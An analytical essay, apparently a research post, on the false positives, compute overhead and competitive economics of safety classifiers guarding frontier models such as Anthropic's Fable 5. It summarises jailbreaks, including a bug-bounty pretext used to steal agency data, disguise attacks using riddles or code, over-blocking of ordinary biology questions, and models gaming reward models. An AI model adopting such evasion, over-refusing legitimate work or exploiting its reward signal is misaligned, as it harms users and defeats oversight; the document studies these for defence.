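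Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous. It tested less capable models, and several could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. By its account, Fable 5 had been tricked into routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with other public models.

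Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This result covers one known technique and predicts little about others. Anthropic also said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

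If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier prevented very little direct harm, because the behaviour it blocked was low-risk and available from other models. It did help bring the product back after 19 days. Developers setting a threshold usually weigh a miss by the harm an attacker could do. Here two models went offline because of a miss that may have been harmless, and a company that expects such a reaction has reason to block more than the danger alone would justify.

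A shared measure of severity might reduce that pressure. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

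The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first criterion. If governments accepted such a scale, a developer could take longer to fix a minor bypass instead of quickly adding a classifier that interrupts ordinary programmers.

### Everyday biology returns

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. It had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and checked that the retrained classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Most of the reduction came from everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and from clinical tasks for healthcare workers.

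Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the 85% is an average over groups that had very different experiences. For example, if professional research accounted for a tenth of the original fallbacks and all of those requests still fell back, an overall cut of 85% would mean a 94% cut for everyone else and no change for researchers.

Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second claim is narrower and could be true even if all biology-related fallbacks together fell by less.

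### Vulnerability finding returns

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, partly in response to customers' complaints, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of the reduction came from greater precision and some from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities.

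Anthropic also calls the change a 60% cut in false positives, but that description is harder to justify. In June it had listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests it meant to block. Permitting these requests helps defenders but doesn't make the classifier better at telling defenders from attackers. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of permitting them from any improvement in the classifier's accuracy.

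The table shows how the rules changed for particular kinds of work.

| Kind of request | Fable 5 at launch | After August 7 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and school biology | Mostly weaker model | Mostly answered | Mostly answered |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Weaker model | Weaker model | Weaker model |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | Weaker model | Weaker model | Answered |
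| Penetration testing, writing exploits | Weaker model | Weaker model | Weaker model |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Fable 5.1 also redirected requests to scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities when the source code wasn't available.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it kept a wider cybersecurity margin because the model was more capable. The safeguards caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

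### Verified access and Fable 5.2

Better rules can't distinguish a legitimate request from a harmful one when the text is identical. Anthropic instead checks who is asking, through two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives security teams models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology and leaves the other safeguards in place.

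Verifying users works by lowering the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose a question about a toxin is 1,000 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If one request in 100,000 from the general public is harmful, this question has about a 1% chance of being harmful. A system set to treat a miss as 999 times as bad as a false positive should block anything above 0.1%, so it should block this question. If vetting lowers the base rate to one in 10 million, the chance falls to about 0.01%, and the same system should answer. The difference comes from information about the user that no text could supply, not from a better classifier. The vetting has to be good, and an attacker who steals a verified account also gets the weaker safeguards.

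The programmes were slow to reach the people who needed them. At launch, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme, in partnership with the US government, but Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations. At that time, the cybersecurity programme covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos.

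Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9 under the same basic arrangement as in June. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but only authorised organisations can use the same model without them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company had recently expanded both programmes, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply for Mythos 5.2.

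Verification spares specialists many small interruptions, but their organisation must first apply and pass the vetting. By default it must also let Anthropic keep its data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could be a problem for a hospital or a security firm with confidential clients. Anthropic is building a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure. A large drug company can probably meet these requirements more easily than a graduate student or a two-person security firm.

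### Who paid for the false positives

An average of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to what any particular user will experience. A small independent test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

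| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifiers blocked 72% of the questions in the first four subjects and none in the other four. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long muscles take to recover after hard exercise. If 5% of a service's questions came from the first four subjects, the classifiers would block 3.6% of all its questions, and most users would never see a block.

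With only 15 questions per subject, the test is weak evidence for the smaller differences between subjects. Its headline finding is that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time if the two rates were the same. The true block rate for computer security could be as high as 18%. The main pattern is much better supported, because it matches Anthropic's statement that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

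The best evidence of the effect on professional biologists also comes from the company. In August, after the update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Admitting this goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, so the statement deserves more weight than complaints.

The classifiers' adverse effects on security staff are easier to infer from the rules than to measure. Until September, defenders searching their own code for vulnerabilities were likely to get the weaker model. Penetration testers were likely to get it even after September. Incident responders, who investigate break-ins that may still be going on, often have to examine suspicious programs without the source code. The restriction on scanning compiled programs could well hinder that work at a time when delay is harmful.

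Reports from individual users are consistent with this but can't show how common the problem was. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions harmless requests that triggered the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy". In the independent test, which ran in Claude Code, every blocked request returned an error message instead of an answer from a fallback model, which would explain why some sessions stopped.

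When the fallback works, the loss depends on how much weaker the second model is. If Opus 5.5, the latest Opus model, provides the answer, Anthropic's own tests give a rough estimate of that loss. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%. On a protein design test, they scored 85.1% and 82.6%. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 without safeguards, so an unverified specialist would probably lose more than these gaps suggest.

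On general work, the loss is smaller. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, scored 60.9%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The benchmarks differ, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the safeguards had become more precise.

Some users thought the complaints missed the point. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to a 5% rate of fallback to Opus was using Opus all the time, because Anthropic would never have given the public an unguarded model. This is a good reply to someone who uses Fable for law or accounting, but a weaker one to a biologist, who got Opus most of the time anyway, or to a developer whose product received a refusal instead of a fallback. It also doesn't show that the margin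 had to be so wide, and thezvi too wants Anthropic to get the fallback rate down to 1% and then 0.1%.

### How 0.05% and 5% can both be right

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a jailbreak classifier refused about 0.05% of queries, and in June that Fable 5's safeguards affected up to 5% of sessions. The two rates can't be compared directly because one is for refused queries and the other is for affected sessions.

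| | System reported in January | Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| What it tries to block | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, distillation, frontier AI development |
| What the figure counts | Queries refused | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| How cautious it is | Thresholds set to refuse very little harmless traffic | Margin widened on purpose |

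Much of the gap could come simply from measuring the older rate per exchange and the newer one per session. A rate of 0.05% per exchange can affect nearly 5% of sessions if each has 100 exchanges. If a typical Fable 5 session had only ten exchanges, a session rate of 5% would mean that about 0.5% of exchanges triggered a fallback, which is ten times the older rate. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the average length of a session, so the true ratio could be anywhere from one to ten, or outside that range.

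Scope seems to matter more for the people affected. In the independent test, Fable 5 blocked 60% of the college chemistry questions from MMLU, whereas the 2025 classifier for chemical weapons had flagged 1.5% of that exam's chemistry questions. Fable 5's designers had chosen to divert most chemistry questions for the time being. A narrow classifier's 0.05% refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a developer could guard all of biology or cybersecurity with so few refusals.

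### Similar problems at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made a similar choice in cybersecurity when it launched GPT-6 Astra with safeguards that it expected to interfere with some legitimate work. These may be harder on users than Anthropic's safeguards, because having a task paused or stopped is worse than getting an answer from a slightly weaker model. OpenAI also has a separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic lists in its benchmark comparison.

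Google's published tests also show false positives concentrated among specialists. Its main probe for Gemini flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts. This evidence can't be used to compare how much legitimate work each company blocks, because Google's rates come from test prompts, Anthropic's come from user sessions, and OpenAI's warning about Astra was a forecast.

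## Whether the costs shrink with scale

Fable 5 was much more capable than the models Anthropic guarded in 2025, and its safeguards interrupted far more harmless work, even though the company had since learned to build more precise classifiers that needed less computing. Whether the drawbacks of hardening shrink with scale depends on what is getting larger. More training data helps fairly reliably, at least for images. A larger classifier helps mainly after adversarial training, and a larger guarded model makes the safeguard's computing overhead relatively smaller. False positives rise again when a missed attack could do more harm.

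### More training data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training one that is merely accurate. In the paper's main example, each class has a typical pattern of d numbers, and every input is one of these patterns plus a lot of random noise.

Suppose the list has 10,000 numbers. The pattern for one class is made of +1s and −1s, the pattern for the other class is its opposite, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, then averages all the examples to estimate the first pattern. It classifies a new input by checking whether the input is more like the estimate or its opposite. An attacker may shift every number by up to 0.5. The accuracies are as follows.

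| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single example is enough for clean accuracy because the errors in the estimate are unrelated to the noise in a new input, so they mostly cancel out over 10,000 numbers. An attacker can make these errors add up by pushing each number in the direction that reduces accuracy most. Averaging more examples makes the errors smaller, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

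Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this problem. If the noise grows with the fourth root of d, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with √d. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so robust training would not necessarily need 55 times as many images.

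The penalty also depends on the type of data. If every number in an ordinary input is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can undo small shifts by rounding, and one training example can again be enough. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why robustness was fairly easy to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 47% of new images correctly under attack, about 50 points below its score on the training images.

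Later experiments support the idea that more data reduces the loss of accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues more than halved the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding unlabelled images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that more examples reduced both clean and robust error in adversarial training of a larger image model's last layer.

A language model can write as many training examples for a text classifier as the developer wants, but the examples may be too similar to help. Bukharin and colleagues suspected this of their extra attack examples.

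### A larger classifier

A robust classifier may also need more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small L is hard to fool with small alterations. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each made of d numbers, and fits their noisy labels more closely than the true rule would. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

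L ≥ √(n × d / p)

The argument has three steps:

1. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that one particular smooth function matches n random labels is therefore tiny, at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p meaningfully different functions.
3. One of those functions is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

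A network needs about n parameters to memorise n examples, but about n × d to memorise them smoothly, where d is the dimension of the data. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid this requirement. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) rederives this rate and extends it to more kinds of data.

To apply the law to real images, Bubeck and Sellke replace the number of pixels with a rough guess at how many independent ways the images vary. For MNIST, this gives a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they get 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest robust networks of the time had about 1 billion. They call these estimates highly speculative. The law gives only a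 minimum size, so a network above it can still be fragile. A developer may also be able to avoid the limit by stopping training before the model fits the noise.

### How far scale has gone with images

Early attempts to measure the effect of scale were discouraging. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that more computing alone would not solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They fitted the results with

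loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The first two terms shrink with scale, but E doesn't. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the network and dataset. Even matching humans would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

Some of this limit comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network. If people got all the other images right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%. The attack had changed some images so much that they no longer clearly showed the original object, and others seemed to show a different one. The sample was very small and came from the research team, but the result is close to the predicted ceiling.

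Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formula to save computing. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, using the same amount of training compute. Making a network half the most efficient size would add only about 10% to the training compute. If text classifiers behave similarly, that would be worthwhile for a safety classifier that runs on every request, because a smaller network needs less computing each time.

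Their best network had a clean accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%, and the best results have improved little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 models on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. For ImageNet, where the attacker may change pixels only half as much, the figures were 78.8% and 62.1%. The leaderboard's newest models were from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

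The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The table compares the average ImageNet model on the leaderboard with the best ordinary model available by the same year.

| Year | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Best ordinary model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 62.6% | 87.5% | 25.0 points |
| 2020 | 60.3% | 90.2% | 30.0 points |
| 2022 | 72.6% | 91.0% | 18.4 points |
| 2023 | 75.9% | 91.0% | 15.1 points |
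| 2024 | 77.4% | 91.0% | 13.7 points |

On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12.4 points in 2019 to 8.1 in 2024. Some of the remaining gap comes from the network designs that robustness researchers use, which are less accurate than the best ordinary designs even without adversarial training. Networks, datasets and training methods all improved during these years, so the table doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale.

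*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimates more directly that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average attack success rate by 13.4 points. But most of its attacks, such as random noise, masks and blurred or stylised images, don't target a particular model's weaknesses. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used adversarial training from the start of pre-training on models that connect images with text, and reports high robustness with little loss of general usefulness.

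### Larger classifiers for text

Size alone is an unreliable defence for text classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Among models judging film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

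Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attack examples, but more computing in total because each round used more. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar result for models that search for relevant documents. Their robustness to attacks followed a predictable trend with size only after adversarial training.

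Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used Howe and colleagues' data to estimate how much computing it takes to harden a spam classifier until GCG succeeds at most 10% of the time, with clean accuracy staying within two points of its starting value. For a model with N parameters, the computing needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model 100 times as large would need about 16 times as much computing to harden but 100 times as much to pretrain on the same text, so hardening would become a smaller share of the total. In the data, that share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters.

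The costs may shrink less with scale than these results suggest. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds, while the largest trained for five against attacks that grew stronger more quickly. This difference probably exaggerated the small models' costs. The four smallest sizes shared a training recipe, but the interval for their exponent, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be useful.

The exponent could also rise for larger models. In a separate experiment, Canale trained general-purpose models not to express risky preferences, such as wanting power. The exponent was 0.48 across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but about 1 for the largest models in an exploratory fit. If classifier hardening followed the same pattern, its share of the training cost would eventually stop falling.

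Attackers benefit from more computing too. At every model size that Howe and colleagues compared, doubling the computing used for adversarial training less than doubled the computing an attacker needed for the same success rate. If each doubling multiplied the attacker's computing by 1.5, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computing and the attacker only 58 times as much. The attacker's advantage was smaller with larger models, though it didn't disappear in any they tested, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

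Attackers can also change methods. The adversarial training used attacks that added a string to the end of the text. Larger models were more robust when the string was slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. Increasing a text classifier's size therefore seems to help more against variations on the attacks used in training than against new kinds of attack.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Breaking the larger models took up to 20 times as much computing, but attacks eventually succeeded about as often. Much of that increase may come from the computing needed to run a larger model rather than from robustness, since GCG runs the target many times and a model with 14 times as many parameters takes roughly 14 times as much computing to run.

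A developer can spend more computing on each input instead of using a larger model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this helps against attacks mainly when the model's training has already made it fairly robust. Most of its tests used small models that process images and text.

### Ready-made guard models

Studies disagree about whether larger guard models are better. Wu and colleagues found that detection consistently improved with size within each family. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found the opposite for two families. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, while ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion and 54.7% with 9 billion. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found no consistent advantage for larger guards. *UniGuard* (2026) found little gain from increasing its guard from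 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and concludes that the structure of the training data matters more than model size for handling unfamiliar formats.

Without comparisons at the same miss rate and with similar training data, these results are weak evidence about whether size reduces false positives.

The evidence for reward models is a little more encouraging. Canale cites a study in which larger reward models led to outputs that a separate gold reward model scored higher. Larger reward models may therefore be harder to exploit during training, but they take more computing to run.

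### A larger guarded model

Inference overhead should fall as the guarded model grows, if the classifier can stay the same size. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter in use. If a classifier with 4 billion parameters processes all of the guarded model's input and output, its overhead is roughly 4 billion divided by the number of parameters the guarded model uses for each token. The last column below assumes that a probe screens all traffic with almost no added computation and sends 5% of it to the classifier.

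| Parameters the guarded model uses per token | Overhead if the classifier reads everything | Overhead if it reads 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 50% | 2.5% |
| 40 billion | 10% | 0.5% |
| 400 billion | 1% | 0.05% |

The classifier costs the same in every row, but its cost relative to the guarded model falls because the model becomes more expensive to run. That relative cost rises if the developer makes the guarded model cheaper to run but not the classifier. It also stops falling if the classifier has to grow along with the model.

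A classifier might have to grow with the model it guards, because a strong model can understand requests and write answers that a weaker classifier can't follow. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a question through computer code, or had the model answer in riddles and call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Their classifiers were much smaller than Claude Opus 4, the model they guarded. Anthropic introduced the exchange classifier to catch such disguises.

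Disguises also made the guarded model less useful to the attacker. Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in plain language, but only 49% and 32.3% under two disguises. A stronger model would probably lose less accuracy under such disguises, so this protection may weaken as models improve.

Translation is a simple way to test whether a guard can understand what a stronger model can. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) translated requests to AI agents into other languages and compared guards of different sizes. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more harmful actions after translation. Guards with at least 12 billion could still recognise attacks, but every significant change in their results was an increase in false positives. Some small guards also blocked too much.

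Probes may avoid the problem because they read the guarded model's own activations. If the model has correctly interpreted a disguised request, the probe may be able to detect that. But Kramár and colleagues' main probe missed twice as many disguised requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, the model whose activations it read. Flash is relatively small, so the result doesn't show whether probes work better on larger models.

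A stronger main model may find more of a reward model's mistakes. Canale cites studies in which more capable AI systems often got higher measured rewards while doing worse at the real task, and in which oversight worked less well as the gap in ability widened. This suggests that a reward model of fixed size will become less adequate, even as its share of the computing falls.

One of Ball and Haupt's experiments gives limited support to that idea. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a guard's scores alone made it less helpful when the guard was ShieldGemma-2B, but not when the guard had 8 billion parameters. But a guard with 125 million parameters reduced helpfulness only about a third as much as ShieldGemma-2B did, though it should have reduced it the most if only relative size mattered.

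### Higher stakes

Sharma and colleagues point out that jailbreaks become more worrying as models get better at tasks related to weapons. Under the threshold rule, a developer should block requests at a lower probability of harm when a miss would do more damage. A better classifier allows fewer false positives at the same miss rate, but the developer may now want a lower one.

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages four standard deviations apart. One request in 100,000 is harmful, and a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false positive. A more capable model then makes a miss 100 times worse, and the developer builds a better classifier, with averages five standard deviations apart. Setting the threshold to minimise expected harm gives these results.

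| Situation | Area under the ROC curve | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, old stakes | 0.998 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Old classifier, higher stakes | 0.998 | 19.8% | 0.08% |
| Better classifier, higher stakes | 0.9998 | 5.7% | 0.03% |

The better classifier avoids most of the extra false positives, but it still blocks more than twice as many harmless requests as the old one did originally. If the averages were six standard deviations apart, it would block only 1.3% of harmless requests. Progress in classification can therefore offset rising stakes if it is fast enough.

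Higher stakes can also bring new subjects within a classifier's scope, as happened with biology and cybersecurity for Fable 5. If the false positive rate on the covered subjects halves but the classifier sees ten times as many harmless questions on them, it produces five times as many false positives. More people may also attack a capable model, a point Howe and colleagues make about larger models in general. With more attempts, a developer needs a lower miss rate to keep the chance of a breach the same.

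Blocking a request prevents little harm once anyone can get the same answer from another model. False positives also inconvenience users less when the fallback model improves, as it did when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5. A developer could therefore stop blocking some older abilities while continuing to guard the newest ones.

### Which costs have measurably fallen

Inference overhead has fallen most clearly. Anthropic cut it from 23.7% to about 1% in a year, mostly by redesigning the safeguard. Overhead is predicted to keep falling as guarded models grow, because a classifier that stays small adds proportionally less compute to a larger model. It is less certain that small classifiers will remain good enough.

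Researchers have also found that, as scale increases, hardening reduces clean accuracy less for images and uses a smaller share of training compute for small text classifiers. Neither trend has been tested on the largest language models. False positives have fallen for narrow classifiers, mainly because of better training data and thresholds, but studies of guard models don't show that false positives fall consistently as the models get larger. Some argue that false positives will keep falling even as models become more dangerous and classifiers cover more subjects, but this hasn't been shown.

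## Whether the costs lead developers to skip high reliability

Developers may stop well short of very high reliability even when computing overhead is only 1% and the refusal rate is only 0.05%. They bear the burden of false positives and extra computing immediately, while much of the harm from a missed attack falls on other people. A developer that adds the safeguard may also lose customers to a rival that sells much the same product without it.

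TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of one such attack. Hackers told Claude they were working on a bug bounty, kept asking after it refused, and eventually used it to steal 150 gigabytes of data from four Mexican state agencies. Anthropic had to investigate and ban the accounts, but the agencies and the people in their records bore most of the harm.

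### The alignment tax

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. Better classifiers reduce the tax. The researcher Paul Christiano also describes ways to get aligned systems built despite the tax, such as persuading companies to accept it.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, separates three kinds of cost. The examples in the last column come from the safeguards described above.

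| Tax | Meaning | Example in hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The system does worse than an unaligned one, or needs more computing to do as well | False positives and inference overhead |
| Development | Staff time, training compute and human feedback | Finding attacks and retraining on them |
| Time to deployment | Delay before release | Waiting for a more precise classifier |

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up for the loss. A system that has to write two drafts for every task has a tax of 100%. By that measure, Ziegler and colleagues' story filter had a tax of 100% to 150%, even though readers hardly noticed a difference.

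Developers can sometimes reduce one tax by accepting an increase in another. With Fable 5's broad biology classifier, for example, Anthropic accepted a higher performance tax to avoid a delay.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, particularly for models sold through an API, because API customers can switch easily. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and both rivals were more widely adopted. Leike points out that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

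The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which the company had trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. Jailbreak classifiers are unlikely to have this advantage, because an honest user gains nothing directly when the system blocks somebody else's request.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company makes $600 million a year from an AI service, after spending $400 million on computing. Misuse of the service could cause a disaster with $100 billion of harm, of which the company would have to pay 2%, or $2 billion. A classifier would cut the chance of this disaster from 0.5% a year to 0.1%, add 1% to the computing bill and drive away 0.5% of customers. (All of these figures are invented.)

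The classifier pays for itself if:

reduction in the chance of disaster × the company's liability > added computing + profit lost with departing customers

The left side is 0.4% × $2 billion, or $8 million a year. The right side is 1% × $400 million plus 0.5% × $600 million, or $7 million, so the company comes out $1 million ahead. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Yearly cost to the company | Expected liability avoided | Net result |
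|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | $8 million | +$1 million |
| Overhead is 24% | $99 million | $8 million | −$91 million |
| 5% of customers leave | $34 million | $8 million | −$26 million |
| Company pays 0.1% of the harm | $7 million | $0.4 million | −$6.6 million |
| Company pays 10% of the harm | $7 million | $40 million | +$33 million |

In every row, the classifier prevents $400 million of expected harm, at least four times its cost. But with overhead near 24%, as it was in early 2025, the cost of computing alone would make the classifier a net loss for the company. At 1%, whether the company gains depends on how many customers leave and how much of the harm it has to pay for. That share is the hardest input to estimate, and it could be close to zero if nobody can trace the attack to the service or if the damages exceed everything the company owns.

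Very high reliability is harder to justify than an ordinary classifier. Suppose a stricter version would cut the chance of disaster further, from 0.1% to 0.02%, but double both costs. The company would have to pay another $7 million to avoid $1.6 million of expected liability, so it would keep the ordinary version, even though the stricter one would prevent another $80 million of expected harm.

### How competition changes the choice

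Suppose two such companies compete. If only one has the classifier, 5% of its customers move to the other, and if both have it, nobody moves. The table shows one company's yearly result relative to a market where neither has the classifier.

| | Rival has the classifier | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company has the classifier | +$4 million | −$26 million |
| Company doesn't | +$30 million | $0 |

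Each company does better without the classifier, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both had it than if neither did. This conflict depends on how easily customers switch. If only 0.5% would switch, each company would do better with the classifier, whatever its rival did.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar conclusion with a model of companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes the results. As more companies enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed instead of safety. A company that can convincingly commit to caution may lead its rivals to slow down too. Companies may also want regulation for selfish reasons, since common rules reduce the pressure to keep up. In the table above, a rule requiring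 both companies to use the classifier would leave each $4 million better off.

In the model, giving companies more resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because they can afford to spend on both safety and capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the related question of how the price of computing affects the way competitors divide their spending between safety and performance.

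Cheaper safeguards may not make systems safer either. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, let users explore a model in which each company chooses how much safety to give up for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains what can follow a safety breakthrough:

1. At any given level of performance, systems become safer than before.
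2. Each company can now raise performance without taking more risk than it used to.
3. Companies compete by doing so, which can use up the whole gain in safety.

This is called risk compensation. It doesn't happen at companies that already perform as well as they practically can, because they have nothing to gain by giving up more safety. Small improvements in safety may therefore do the most good at careless companies and the least at moderately careful ones.

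A better classifier gives its developer the same kind of choice, between fewer missed attacks and fewer false positives. Anthropic seems to have used most of the improvement in the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested to reduce false positives and computing overhead, with no apparent loss of robustness. A developer with no classifier has no false positives to reduce, so the only improvement it could get from adopting one is fewer missed attacks.

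Competition doesn't always lead to early deployment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses rivalry between states over risky technologies. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind holds off using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. All of these models cover safety spending or risk in general, and their results follow from assumptions about what competitors want, so we can't use them to estimate how many customers a developer loses by adding a jailbreak classifier.

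### How users react to refusals

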